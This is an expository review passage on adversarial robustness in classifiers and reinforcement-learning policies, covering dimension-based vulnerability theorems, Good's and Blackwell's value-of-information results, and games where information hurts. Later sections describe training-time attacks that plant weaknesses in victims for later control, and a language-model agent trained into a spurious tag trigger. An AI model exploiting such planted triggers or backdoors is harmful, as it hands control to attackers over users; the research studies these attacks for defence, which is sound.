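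One of their results concerns training that guarantees correct classification only within a distance ε of each training point. Suppose the data form a flat two-dimensional sheet, with training points on a regular grid just dense enough that every point of the sheet is within ε of one. The guarantee then covers at most π/d of the region within ε of the sheet, which is 31 per cent for d = 10 and 0.3 per cent for d = 1,000.

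Yet the effect of codimension on vulnerability depends on the learning method. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, and the number of examples it needs depends on k, not on d. In one of their constructions, it needs fewer examples by a factor that grows exponentially with k.

### Do real images fit the theorems?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images do not satisfy the assumptions made by Gilmer's and Shafahi's teams. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and the distribution of images becomes more concentrated as resolution increases, which ought to help a classifier. The objection does not apply to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument, which assumes concentrated data.

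Shafahi and colleagues largely agree about resolution. They proved that copying each pixel of a handwritten digit into a b-by-b block leaves the fundamental limit on robustness unchanged. If every classifier of the small images is open to attacks of length ε, every classifier of the large ones is open to attacks of length bε, which is the same change per pixel. Ordinary networks did become more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have nearly the same dimension (3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable, so they suggest that image complexity matters more than dimension.

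Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated, meaning that most of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the input dimension grows. If every class is concentrated and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, but the proof gives no general method for finding it.

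Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how concentrated real images are. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. The exact values are uncertain because estimating the volumes required expanding each class to at least 30,000 images by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering them. But Shafahi's guarantee requires λ to be below roughly π times the attack's mean squared change per pixel, and that change is typically between 0.000001 and 0.0001. The measured values are thousands of times too large, so the theorem gives no guarantee for these images.

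Vulnerability still increased with resolution. The team trained 192 networks on three sets of images, with four architectures, four training or defence methods and four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels wide. They shrank large photographs to each resolution, so the larger versions contained real extra detail. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change an attack needed to succeed 90 per cent of the time fell by a factor of about 6 on one set of images and more than 20 on another. The team leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

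The choice of budget matters here as well. On the food photographs, where the factor was about 6, the number of inputs rose 39-fold. The squared Euclidean length of a change is its mean squared value multiplied by the number of inputs, so the length needed for a successful attack grew from about 2.0 to 5.2. The high-resolution network was more vulnerable per pixel but less vulnerable by total length. The comparison also depends on whether one measures the success of attacks or the accuracy that remains, because high-resolution networks were usually more accurate without an attack and could still be more accurate under very small attacks.

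In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) attribute adversarial vulnerability to what networks learn. They adjusted random noise until a network confidently assigned it to a chosen category, then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images filled. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas photographs of a single category fill only 10 to 20. A region that fills nearly every dimension passes close to almost any image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the region. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions were more robust. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the number of inputs a network receives can matter less than how many dimensions these regions fill.

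### Attackers who control only some inputs

In most of this research, the attacker can change every input. An opponent in a game controls only part of the victim's observation, and *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* by Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) is closer to that case. They let the attacker change only a randomly chosen part V of the input space X. For networks trained on three image collections, the success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity:

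ε × (dim V/dim X)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1 as before.

With a limit on each pixel, q is 1, so an attacker who controls half as many pixels needs twice the budget for the same success rate. With a Euclidean limit, q is 2, and the attacker needs √2 times the budget. The rule does not fully hold for p = 1, where the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes.

The formula follows from a linear classifier. The smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary equals the gap between the classifier's output and its decision threshold, divided by the norm of the weights on the inputs the attacker can change. If those inputs are a random fraction of the total, their weights contribute, on average, the same fraction of the sum of |wᵢ|^q. The norm is the q-th root of that sum, which gives the exponent 1/q. Godfrey and colleagues regard the formula's close fit to the measurements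 as support for explanations based on locally linear networks. Shafahi's theorem suggests a different dependence on dim V that does not obviously match the measurements, but Godfrey and colleagues do not call it refuted, because it is a bound and was not meant to predict success rates.

Attack success fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10 per cent of the inputs. This threshold probably depends on the perturbation budget. Under the formula for a per-pixel limit, controlling a tenth of the pixels is like controlling all of them with a tenth of the budget, and ordinary image classifiers often fail even at that smaller budget.

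Adding inputs that the attacker cannot reach lowers dim V/dim X. In the linear example, an attacker who controls k of the d inputs can move the output by about 0.8εk/√d. With ε = 0.1 and k = 24, this shift is 0.19 for an observation with 100 inputs and 0.10 for one with 400. Adding 24 more inputs that the attacker controls to the 100-input observation raises the shift from 0.19 to 0.34. A larger observation space can therefore make a policy more or less vulnerable, depending on whether the attacker controls the added inputs.

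This protection assumes that the weights on the attacker's inputs shrink when the designer adds more inputs. If training leaves the weights on the attacker's 24 inputs unchanged, the extra inputs do not help. Godfrey and colleagues did not test this assumption, because they varied V while keeping each network and its input size fixed. They also chose V at random, and an attacker who can pick which inputs to change may do better.

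### From changed actions to lost return

For a policy, a changed output matters only if it leads to worse results. Andam and colleagues' bound connects the two on average over the states a policy visits. The original version by Zhang and colleagues compares the expected return without an attacker, V(s), with the worst-case value Ṽ(s) in every state:

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] R_max × D_max.

D_max is the largest shift in action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state, where Andam and colleagues' D is an average.

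A rough derivation shows why the constant is so large. At each step, the attack changes the action with probability at most D_max. A changed action may put the robot in a different state, and from then on it can lose at most 2R_max/(1−γ), the difference between the best and worst possible returns. The derivation uses this maximum loss for every changed action. Summing the expected losses over all steps, with later steps discounted, contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ).

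With γ = 0.99, the constant is 19,802 R_max, so this version is about as loose as Andam and colleagues'. Suppose the policy in the linear example draws its action from a normal distribution with mean o and standard deviation 1. With ε = 0.1 and only 16 inputs, the output can shift by 0.32, which gives a D_max of about 0.13. The bound then permits a loss of about 2,500 R_max, over ten times the largest possible loss. It rules out some possible losses only when ε is below about 0.008 for 16 inputs, or 0.0003 for 10,000.

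*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025), a study of removing weights from policy networks, writes the bound in terms of the network's sensitivity to its inputs. The lost return is at most αcLε, where α is the constant above, c depends on how random the policy's actions are, and L is an upper limit on how far the network's outputs can move per unit of change in its inputs. The number of inputs affects the bound through L. In the linear example, L is about 0.8√d when the change to each input is limited separately, and about 1 when the Euclidean length of the whole change is limited.

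Even a tight upper bound could not establish that larger observations make policies more vulnerable. A small bound guarantees that a policy is safe, but an attack may not exist even when the bound is large. The classifier results make it plausible that an attacker with more inputs can change a policy's actions more, though how much this reduces return depends on the task.

The return a policy loses under attack is hard to predict from classifiers, because a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next image, while a robot's wrong action changes its next state. Pedley and colleagues point out that small errors can build up over a long episode until the policy fails completely. A runner pushed slightly off balance at every step may end up in a posture it never encountered in training. It may also recover if it later receives accurate observations. Two policies whose actions are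 equally easy to change can therefore lose very different amounts of return.

These theorems leave out the physical limits on an adversarial policy. The attack on the weighted sum requires raising some inputs and lowering others at will, but an opponent's joints have limited ranges, its limbs cannot pass through each other, and it needs time to move between poses. The opponent may therefore have fewer independent choices than joint positions, and the number of these choices corresponds to m in the grouped example. Under Godfrey's formula, the opponent's larger changes could make up for controlling fewer inputs, but the linear approximation may not hold for changes that large.

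Even if the linear example did apply, it would predict only a modest effect for the Sumo comparison. Going from 15 to 24 independently controlled inputs increases the largest possible shift by 60 per cent if the total size of the observation stays the same, but by only 26 per cent if the attacker controls every input.

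## Why extra information cannot hurt an ideal agent

The results on classifiers describe how much an attacker can change the output of a given network. An ideal agent could prevent such changes by ignoring any input it had reason to distrust. Decision theorists have proved a theorem based on this idea, which Gleave and colleagues contrast with their victims' behaviour. The theorem concerns a Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

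### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes it as a reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to an equally correct one based on less. C. D. Broad and John Maynard Keynes had raised the same problem decades earlier. Good answered that the bettor can expect to make better decisions with more evidence. Frank Ramsey had proved a version of this result in the 1920s, which appeared in print as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

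Suppose an agent must choose one of several actions, and its reward also depends on which of several hypotheses H₁, H₂, … is true. Write uᵢⱼ for the reward from action j when hypothesis i is true. If the agent chooses at once, it expects

V₀ = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

Now let it first make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂, …. It can choose a different action after each result, so before observing it expects

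V₁ = Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

Bayes' rule gives P(Eₖ) P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) = P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ). Let g(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ, which is the part of action j's expected reward that comes from cases where the result is Eₖ. Then

V₁ = Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k), while V₀ = maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k).

The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. An agent that observes picks the best action for each result, while one that does not must use the same action for all of them. Choosing separately for each result can never give a smaller total, so V₁ ≥ V₀. V₁ and V₀ are equal only if a single action is best for every result that can occur.

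For example, suppose the state is A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise, and a correct guess gives a reward of 1. A signal reads A or B and is right 80 per cent of the time in either state. The table gives g for each guess and reading.

| | Signal reads A | Signal reads B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess A | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Guess B | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Best guess for each reading | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

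An agent that ignores the signal should always guess A, which earns 0.6. An agent that follows the signal earns 0.8.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* also explains the theorem with a graph. If the agent believes A with probability p, its best guess earns p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and the graph of this reward against p is V-shaped. The signal raises p from 0.6 to about 0.86 in 56 per cent of cases and lowers it to about 0.27 in the rest. The average of p is still 0.6, but because the graph is V-shaped, the average reward at the two new values of p (0.8) is higher than the reward at their average (0.6).

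Skyrms shows that this version holds even when the agent cannot state what it will learn. The agent only has to trust its future beliefs, meaning that if it knew it would later assign some probability to a claim, it would assign that probability now. An agent that expects someone to fool it does not trust its future beliefs in this way.

### A signal that an attacker can invert

Suppose an attacker inverts the signal with probability q, regardless of the state, and the agent knows q. If the agent follows the signal, it now earns 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q on average.

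| Probability of inversion (q) | Follow the signal | Ignore it | Guess the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The agent should stop following the signal once q exceeds 1/3, and above 2/3 it should guess the opposite of the signal. It can always earn at least 0.6. A signal that is always inverted is as useful as an unaltered one to an agent that knows about the inversion. An agent that still trusts the inverted signal earns only 0.2, much less than it would earn with no signal. The attacker does the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the agent believes about the signal.

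The agent may not know q, and the attacker may choose q after studying the agent's rule. Ignoring the signal still guarantees 0.6. No rule guarantees more, because the attacker can set q to 1/2, which turns the signal into noise. An attacker with full control over the inversion can therefore make the signal useless, but cannot push an agent that plans for the worst case below 0.6. If the agent knows that q is at most 0.1, following the signal guarantees 0.74, so even a signal that is partly under attack can help.

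The same reasoning applies to a policy's worst-case return. Suppose a policy π uses an observation o, and a designer adds components e that an attacker controls completely. The policy π′(a | o, e) = π(a | o) ignores e, so it acts as π does however the attacker changes e. Adding e therefore cannot lower the best achievable return under attack, provided that the addition gives the attacker no new influence over o or the environment. The random policy in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example is an extreme case, since it ignores its whole observation.

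### Comparing two observations

Good's theorem compares observing something with observing nothing, but a designer more often has to choose between two observations. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one observation is better than another for every purpose. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: one experiment is more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, any pattern of expected losses achievable with the second is also achievable with the first.

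Blackwell related this to a simple operation that later writers call garbling. Suppose Q₁(y | x) is the probability that the first experiment gives reading y in state x. The second experiment is a garbling of the first if

Q₂(y′ | x) = Σ_y K(y′ | y) Q₁(y | x)

for some rule K that does not depend on x. In other words, one can simulate the second experiment by taking readings from the first and adding noise or discarding detail, without knowing the true state. Blackwell proved that an experiment is more informative than all its garblings. He also proved the converse for problems with two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gives a new proof that the two comparisons agree and extends it to experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes.

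K turns the honest signal into the attacker's inverted one by swapping the readings with probability q. Because the inverted signal is a garbling of the honest one, no attack of this kind can raise the agent's best reward above 0.8. At q = 1 the agent can swap the readings back, so the two signals are equally informative.

Deleting part of an observation is also a garbling, so an observation that contains a smaller one is at least as useful for every possible reward. But Blackwell's ordering does not rank many pairs of observations. For example, someone who rolls a die might report whether the number is even or whether it is above three. Neither report is a garbling of the other, and which is more useful depends on what you are betting on. The ordering therefore gives no general reason to prefer an observation with more dimensions when it lacks information that the smaller one includes.

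### What the theorem assumes

Good's theorem is about the reward an agent expects according to its own probabilities. The agent earns that much on average only if its beliefs about how the signal arises are correct. The agent that trusted an always-inverted signal expected 0.8 but earned 0.2, and its only mistake was assuming that the signal was honest. A policy trained by self-play has a similar problem if it relies on patterns that held for its training opponents and then meets an attacker that doesn't follow them. The theorem also requires beliefs precise enough to fit a single set of probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it fails for agents with vaguer beliefs under several plausible decision rules.

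Extra information is guaranteed not to hurt only if observing and processing it use no resources. The honest signal in the example is worth 0.2, so an agent should decline it if the time, energy or opportunities lost in reading it are worth more than that. For a neural network, these resources include the extra training it may need to learn what a new input means.

Skyrms points out that the agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. He gives two examples of agents who don't meet this condition. A prisoner expects a captor to insert a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser draws the right conclusions but then chooses the worst action.

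Suppose the signal in the example is honest, but the agent expects to do the opposite of what it reads with probability f. Its expected payoff is then 0.8 − 0.6f, the same as if an attacker inverted the signal with that probability. If f exceeds 1/3, the agent would be better off never receiving the signal. It cannot solve the problem by resolving to ignore the signal, because the fault lies in how it acts on what it reads, but someone else could help by removing the signal. This is the case in which withholding observations makes sense, and whether it helps depends on the agent's error rate as well as on the attacker.

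Finally, observing must not change the world in ways that matter to the decision. Skyrms illustrates this with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up.

The theorem can also fail when someone has predicted the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she has predicted that the player will leave behind another box containing $1,000. Suppose she first offers the player a look inside the closed box. Players who treat their own choice as evidence about the prediction may refuse. They expect that after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and they take this as evidence that the closed box is empty. Skyrms uses this case to show that the theorem fails in decision theories that count such evidence. The theorem still holds in Good's setting, where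 the probabilities of states do not depend on which action the agent chooses.

### Zero-sum games

Good's conclusion also holds in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, even though an opponent reacts to the player. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, proved that additional information never has negative value for the player who receives it. Their result allows continuous observations and actions, but requires payoffs that are bounded and vary continuously with the players' actions. It extends earlier work by Marcin Pęski on games with finitely many possibilities.

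The running robot illustrates the proof. Let v be the runner's chance of winning at equilibrium with a small observation, and v⁺ its chance at equilibrium with a larger observation that contains the small one. The blocker has the same information in both cases.

1. Freeze the blocker at its equilibrium policy from the game with the larger observation.
2. The runner with the small observation can win at least v against this blocker, because v is the lowest figure to which any blocker can hold it.
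3. With the blocker frozen, the runner faces an ordinary decision problem, so by Blackwell's result it can do at least as well with the larger observation.
4. The most it can win against this blocker with the larger observation is v⁺. Therefore v⁺ ≥ v.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel treat games in which each player acts once, but the argument that an agent can ignore extra inputs also applies to a whole episode. The runner's guaranteed result is the highest worst-case result that any of its policies achieves across all blockers. A larger observation adds policies the runner can choose from and leaves the set of blockers unchanged, so the guaranteed result cannot fall. This holds even if the blocker knows what the runner observes, because the worst case already allows for a blocker that knows the runner's whole policy.

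The guarantee applies to performance against the worst-case opponent. An optimal runner with a larger observation may still win less often against a particular weak blocker, because protecting itself against strong ones can mean passing up easy wins. A lower win rate against one opponent therefore does not show that a policy is suboptimal.

The comparison also has to keep the rest of the game fixed, as one of Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel's examples shows. Two players each guess which of four equally likely numbers is correct. If player 1 is right, she receives 5 from player 2 when their guesses match and 12 when they differ. If she is wrong, nobody pays.

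Suppose both players see the same reading, which is right 90 per cent of the time. Both guess that number, and player 1 earns 4.5 on average. Now suppose they receive separate readings, and player 1's is right only 85 per cent of the time while player 2's is still right 90 per cent of the time. Player 1's average rises to 4.845 because player 2 can no longer copy her reliably. Less information does hurt her when nothing else changes. If player 1 instead sees the shared reading with enough added noise to lower its accuracy to 85 per cent, player 2 can still usually copy her, and she earns only about 4.26.

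### Games in which information hurts

When the players' interests are not strictly opposed, extra information can make an optimal player worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a card game from Bassan and colleagues. A card is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 guesses its colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If the guesses match, each player receives $2, even if both are wrong. If they differ, the player who is right receives $6 and the other receives nothing.

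If neither player has seen the card, player 2 does best to name the colour player 1 didn't, and each earns $3 on average. If both have seen it, each names the true colour and earns $2, a dollar less.

Changing who sees the card explains why.

| Who has seen the card | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $3 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |
| Only player 2, and player 1 knows it | $1 | $4 |
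| Only player 1, and player 2 knows it | $2 | $2 |
| Only player 1, in secret | $6 | $0 |

If player 1 looks at the card in secret, she names the true colour, player 2 names the other one, and she earns $6. If player 2 knows that she has looked, he copies her guess and she earns $2, less than the $3 she could expect without looking. She would like to restore the $3 by promising to ignore what she saw and guess at random. But if player 2 believed her and named the other colour, she could earn $6 by breaking the promise, so he has no reason to believe it. The information harms her because player 2 knows she has it and she cannot credibly promise not to use it.

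If the players cared only about the difference between their winnings, the game would be zero-sum. Player 1 would then expect a difference of zero whether or not she openly looked at the card. The harm in the original game depends on the total prize falling from $6 to $4, which cannot happen when one player's loss is the other's gain.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) describes a similar effect among people who can make offers they cannot take back. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would rather accept $16,000 than keep it. Whoever makes a binding offer first gets the better price, because the other can only accept it or lose the sale. If they bargain by letter, a buyer who cannot receive mail has an advantage, since no letter from the seller can deter him from committing to $16,000.

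Schelling adds that the other side must know the buyer is unreachable. Otherwise the seller might commit to $19,000 at the same time, and there would be no sale. *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, a discussion of his later book, quotes a commercial example in which a firm hands the debts it is owed to a collecting agency, making itself unavailable to hear the debtors' pleas or threats.

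Information can also prevent people from insuring each other. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry year, and another does the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the two can agree in advance to share and be sure of 50 sacks each. But if a perfect forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer about to have a good year has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or nothing. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that risk-averse traders in such a market would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

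The harm depends on who learns the news and when. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, all traders have the same goods, and a trader who alone learns next year's state can raise his consumption in the more likely state from 200 to 333 units. If everyone learns it, prices adjust and nobody's consumption changes. Public news can still be valuable if it lets people change what they produce. *The Two Faces of Information* models both the loss of insurance and the benefit of better preparation, and identifies conditions under which the loss is larger, making even free and precise public information undesirable.

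Some uses of reinforcement learning resemble these games. A self-driving car and a pedestrian both want to avoid a collision. A pedestrian who knows that the car detects everyone and always stops can step into the road and make it wait, but he might hesitate in front of a car that could not see him. Better observation could then slow the car down even if its policy were optimal. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that optimal policies may be exploitable in collaborative games such as driving, and give this as their reason for studying zero-sum games.

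In a zero-sum game, a policy is not optimal if its worst-case result is lower than the best that a policy with fewer observations could guarantee. An attacker may exploit it through the extra observations, but a better policy with the same observations would do at least as well in the worst case as any policy without them. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, a runner could act like the masked runner when the blocker lies down at the start and like the ordinary runner otherwise. If it could tell the two cases apart immediately, it would do as well as the masked runner against the original adversary and as well as the ordinary runner against the normal blocker. A new adversary might still beat this runner, and the theorem does not guarantee that training would find a policy that no adversary can exploit.

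## How learned policies are misled by inputs they should ignore

An ideal policy could ignore any input that an attacker controls, but a neural network has to learn which inputs to ignore and may learn this badly. On this view, vulnerability comes from faulty learning, and extra observations only add inputs that the network may fail to ignore. Lu and colleagues tested the idea with an attacker that controls only a cheap-talk channel. Its messages can't hide the state or change the dynamics or reward, so any harm they do must come from how the victim learns.

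### Two propositions about cheap talk

The attacker picks a function f that stays fixed throughout the victim's training, and in every state s the victim receives the pair (s, f(s)). The attacker never sees the victim's actions or network weights. The victim trains on the attacker's messages from the first step, whereas Gleave and colleagues' adversaries showed unfamiliar poses to a policy that had already been trained.

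Suppose the victim stores its policy as a table, with a separate entry for every combination of state and message. No attacker can influence this victim's behaviour if the initial entries for each state are the same for every message (Proposition 1). The proof compares two copies of the victim, one receiving messages from f and the other from another function, g.

1. Before training, the copies act alike in every state, because the initial entries do not depend on the message.
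2. If they have acted alike so far, they face the same probabilities of each transition and reward, since neither depends on the message.
3. The learning rule then changes the entry for (s, f(s)) in one table exactly as it changes the entry for (s, g(s)) in the other, so the copies still act alike.

The last step works because changing one entry in a table leaves all the others as they were.

Proposition 2 covers any learner, tabular or not, that always converges to an optimal policy in a Markov decision process. States paired with their messages also form a Markov decision process, so the learner converges to an optimal policy there too. Because f fixes the message in each state s, that policy is equivalent to one that chooses actions from s alone. Its values satisfy the same equations as in the original task, so the victim eventually earns the same return as it would without the channel.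 This is the learning counterpart of Good's theorem, but it does not limit how long learning takes, and Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker may still slow the victim's learning a great deal.

Both results require the attacker to add to the observation without changing the rest of it. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) instead studies an attacker that replaces the state the victim perceives during training. The victim then learns the best policy for false transitions rather than for the real environment, even if it uses a tabular method.

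Proposition 1 also leaves a gap once training ends. Table entries for messages that the attacker never sent during training keep their initial values. If the attacker then sends one of those messages, the victim acts as it did before training. The attacker can therefore choose only between trained and untrained behaviour in each state.

### Harm, help and control

Lu and colleagues trained their attackers with evolution strategies, a method that tries many random variants of the parameters and moves towards those that score well. To score a variant, they trained new victims from scratch with PPO while that variant supplied the messages, and averaged the victims' reward over the whole of training. For Cartpole, in which the victim balances a pole on a moving cart, they trained more than eight million victims, which took two hours on four graphics processors. The attacker needs a simulator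 in which to train a great many copies of the victim, but no access to the real one.

The other tasks were Pendulum, Reacher (in which a robot arm moves to a target) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the message | Message's share of the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Pendulum | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Reacher | 10 | 4 | 29% |
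| Breakout | 400 | 32 | 7% |

Victims that received hostile messages learned much worse than victims that received zeros or the outputs of a random network. When Lu and colleagues trained the messages to help, victims learned faster. In Cartpole, the helpful messages helped more than the outputs of a policy that had already learned the task.

Extra observation dimensions did no damage by themselves in these tests, and the harm depended on what the attacker put in them. In Pendulum, victims given two extra zeros in their observations learned about as well as victims with no channel, and random messages improved learning. In Cartpole, widening the hostile channel added little harm. These are small tasks, though, and each result comes from ten victims facing a single trained attacker, so it is unclear how much attackers vary.

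Planning for the victim's whole course of learning made the attack stronger. Lu and colleagues also tried an attacker that used reinforcement learning to adapt its messages while the victim trained. Although this attacker had the added freedom to randomise its messages and change them over time, the victim eventually learned to ignore the channel.

The attack also works on existing inputs. Vischer and colleagues found that Cartpole's best policy needs only two of the four state variables. When Lu and colleagues' attacker perturbed the other two, it did about as much harm as it had through a separate channel. An attacker that could perturb the state itself did far more harm, but it could also make different states look alike, which cheap talk can't do.

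In a second set of experiments, the attacker tried to control the victim after training. It used one set of messages during training to plant a weakness and another set afterwards to exploit it. Its goal was to move the cart to a chosen point, hold the pendulum at a chosen angle, or bring the arm to a target other than the victim's own. It had one attempt against a victim it had never encountered. In all three tasks, it performed nearly as well as a PPO agent that controlled the system directly.

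The messages sent during training contributed to this success. In Reacher, Lu and colleagues trained an attacker against a finished victim that had trained with random messages, and the attacker did not gain full control. In Pendulum, they compared ten victims trained with the planted messages and ten trained with random ones. As the message changed, the actions of the victims trained with planted messages varied much more widely, and all ten responded in nearly the same way. An attack prepared on simulated victims could therefore work on a new one.

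### How messages interfere with learning

A neural network uses the same weights for every observation, so an update after one observation also changes its output for others. A linear model shows how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the victim predicts a value as the weighted sum w·x, and its prediction for observation x is off by e. A gradient step of size η changes the prediction for another observation x′ by

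ηe(x·x′), where x·x′ = s·s′ + m·m′ if x = (s, m) and x′ = (s′, m′).

A table gives each pair of state and message its own coordinate, so the dot product x·x′ is zero for any two different pairs. In the linear model, the attacker can change x·x′ by changing the messages.

For example, two states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), might need opposite predictions. Without messages, their dot product x·x′ is 0, so learning about one doesn't affect the other. If the attacker appends the number 3 to both, x·x is 10 and x·x′ is 9. Each update to one state's prediction then moves the other's 90 per cent as far, in the wrong direction. The victim can still learn the right answer by giving the message no weight, as Proposition 2 would suggest. But its steps have to be about 19 times smaller to keep learning stable, so it separates the two states much more slowly. A helpful sender would append 3 to one state and −3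 to the other, so that each update moved both predictions in the right direction.

Lu and colleagues looked for this kind of interference in Cartpole. They collected each victim's experience while it was still learning and sorted it into ten groups by time step within the episode. They then computed the weight update each group would produce and compared the directions of these updates. Updates from early in the episode conflicted with those from the end when the messages were hostile, but pointed in similar directions when the messages were helpful.

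This fits their explanation, although a victim failing for some other reason might also produce conflicting updates. A second difference between a network and the table in Proposition 1 is that the network's initial outputs already depend on the message. This difference probably matters little, since victims that received random messages learned normally or better.

*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows in theory how an agent can get stuck with a bad policy when features share a dimension in its encoding. Its example agent has to encode three features in two dimensions, so two of them must share a dimension. If the current policy never needs features 1 and 2 together, the best encoding for it puts those two in the same dimension. A better policy might need both at once, but under this encoding it would make errors that reduce its reward, so the agent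 has no incentive to switch. An attacker might make such traps more likely by adding features for the policy to encode, though the example doesn't include an attacker.

### Overfitting to irrelevant observations

Policies also learn to rely on the wrong inputs when nobody is attacking them. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with a reward for moving forward. The policies relied heavily on the timer and scoreboard, which change predictably as the player advances. A policy that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training reward as one that saw the whole screen. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

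An attacker who could change the timer might make such a policy act as if it were at a different point in the level. Song and colleagues did not test this.

They then isolated the effect in a linear control problem. The observation contained the state twice, once as 100 numbers whose encoding never changed and once as 1,000 numbers whose encoding changed from level to level. Within a single level, a policy can give weight α to the first part and 1 − α to the second, and every α works equally well, but only α = 1 still works on a new level. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

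The claim about dimensions seems to have less support in a simpler version of the problem, with only one time step, for which Song and colleagues derived the exact expected test cost. With 10 state variables, 1,000 irrelevant inputs and 10 training levels, the training data cover only 100 of the 1,010 directions in which the observation can vary. Gradient descent never changes the weights along the other 910, so they keep their random starting values. The formula gives a test cost of about 50, almost all of it from these unchanged weights, compared with 5 for a policy that does nothing. Even with unlimited irrelevant inputs, the cost rises only to about 55. Making the starting weights a tenth as large reduces it to about 0.5.

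An attacker could exploit the weights left over from random initialization. Of the 910 untrained directions, 900 lie entirely within the irrelevant inputs, and the initialization alone determines how the policy responds along them.

The choice of network also matters when the observation stays the same. Song and colleagues gave three image networks only the irrelevant part of the observation, so they had to memorise levels to do well. One network memorised 30 levels, and another memorised 2 but not 5. The third, which had generalised best in other tests, couldn't memorise even 2. Adding layers to the linear policies also narrowed the gap between training and test performance, although the extra layers didn't let those policies represent anything new.

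A policy can help create the correlation that misleads it, a problem that *Bad Habits* (2023) introduced as "policy confounding". *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes an agent that must collect a key near the start of a corridor and then open a door at the end. The agent observes its location and whether it has the key. Once it reliably collects the key first, it always has the key when it gets near the door, so it can learn to act on location alone. If it then starts next to the door without the key, it walks to the door and earns nothing. An adversary could exploit such a habit by pushing the agent off its usual path.

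In three simple environments, Suau found that agents whose updates used the total value of each action failed when they were off their usual paths, while agents whose updates used the advantage coped. The advantage is how much better an action is than the average for what the agent takes to be its situation. It gives more weight to rare cases, such as being near the door without the key.

Language-model agents can pick up irrelevant cues too. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 500 factual questions suited to web search and 500 mathematics problems suited to a Python interpreter. They put an irrelevant tag on all the factual questions. In the clearest case, the tag resembled web-index metadata, and the trained agent searched the web on 40.1 per cent of a separate set of mathematics problems with the tag and 0.9 per cent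 without it. Anyone able to insert the tag could therefore trigger unnecessary searches. Accuracy was nearly the same with and without the tag, so a test that checked only answers would have missed the problem.

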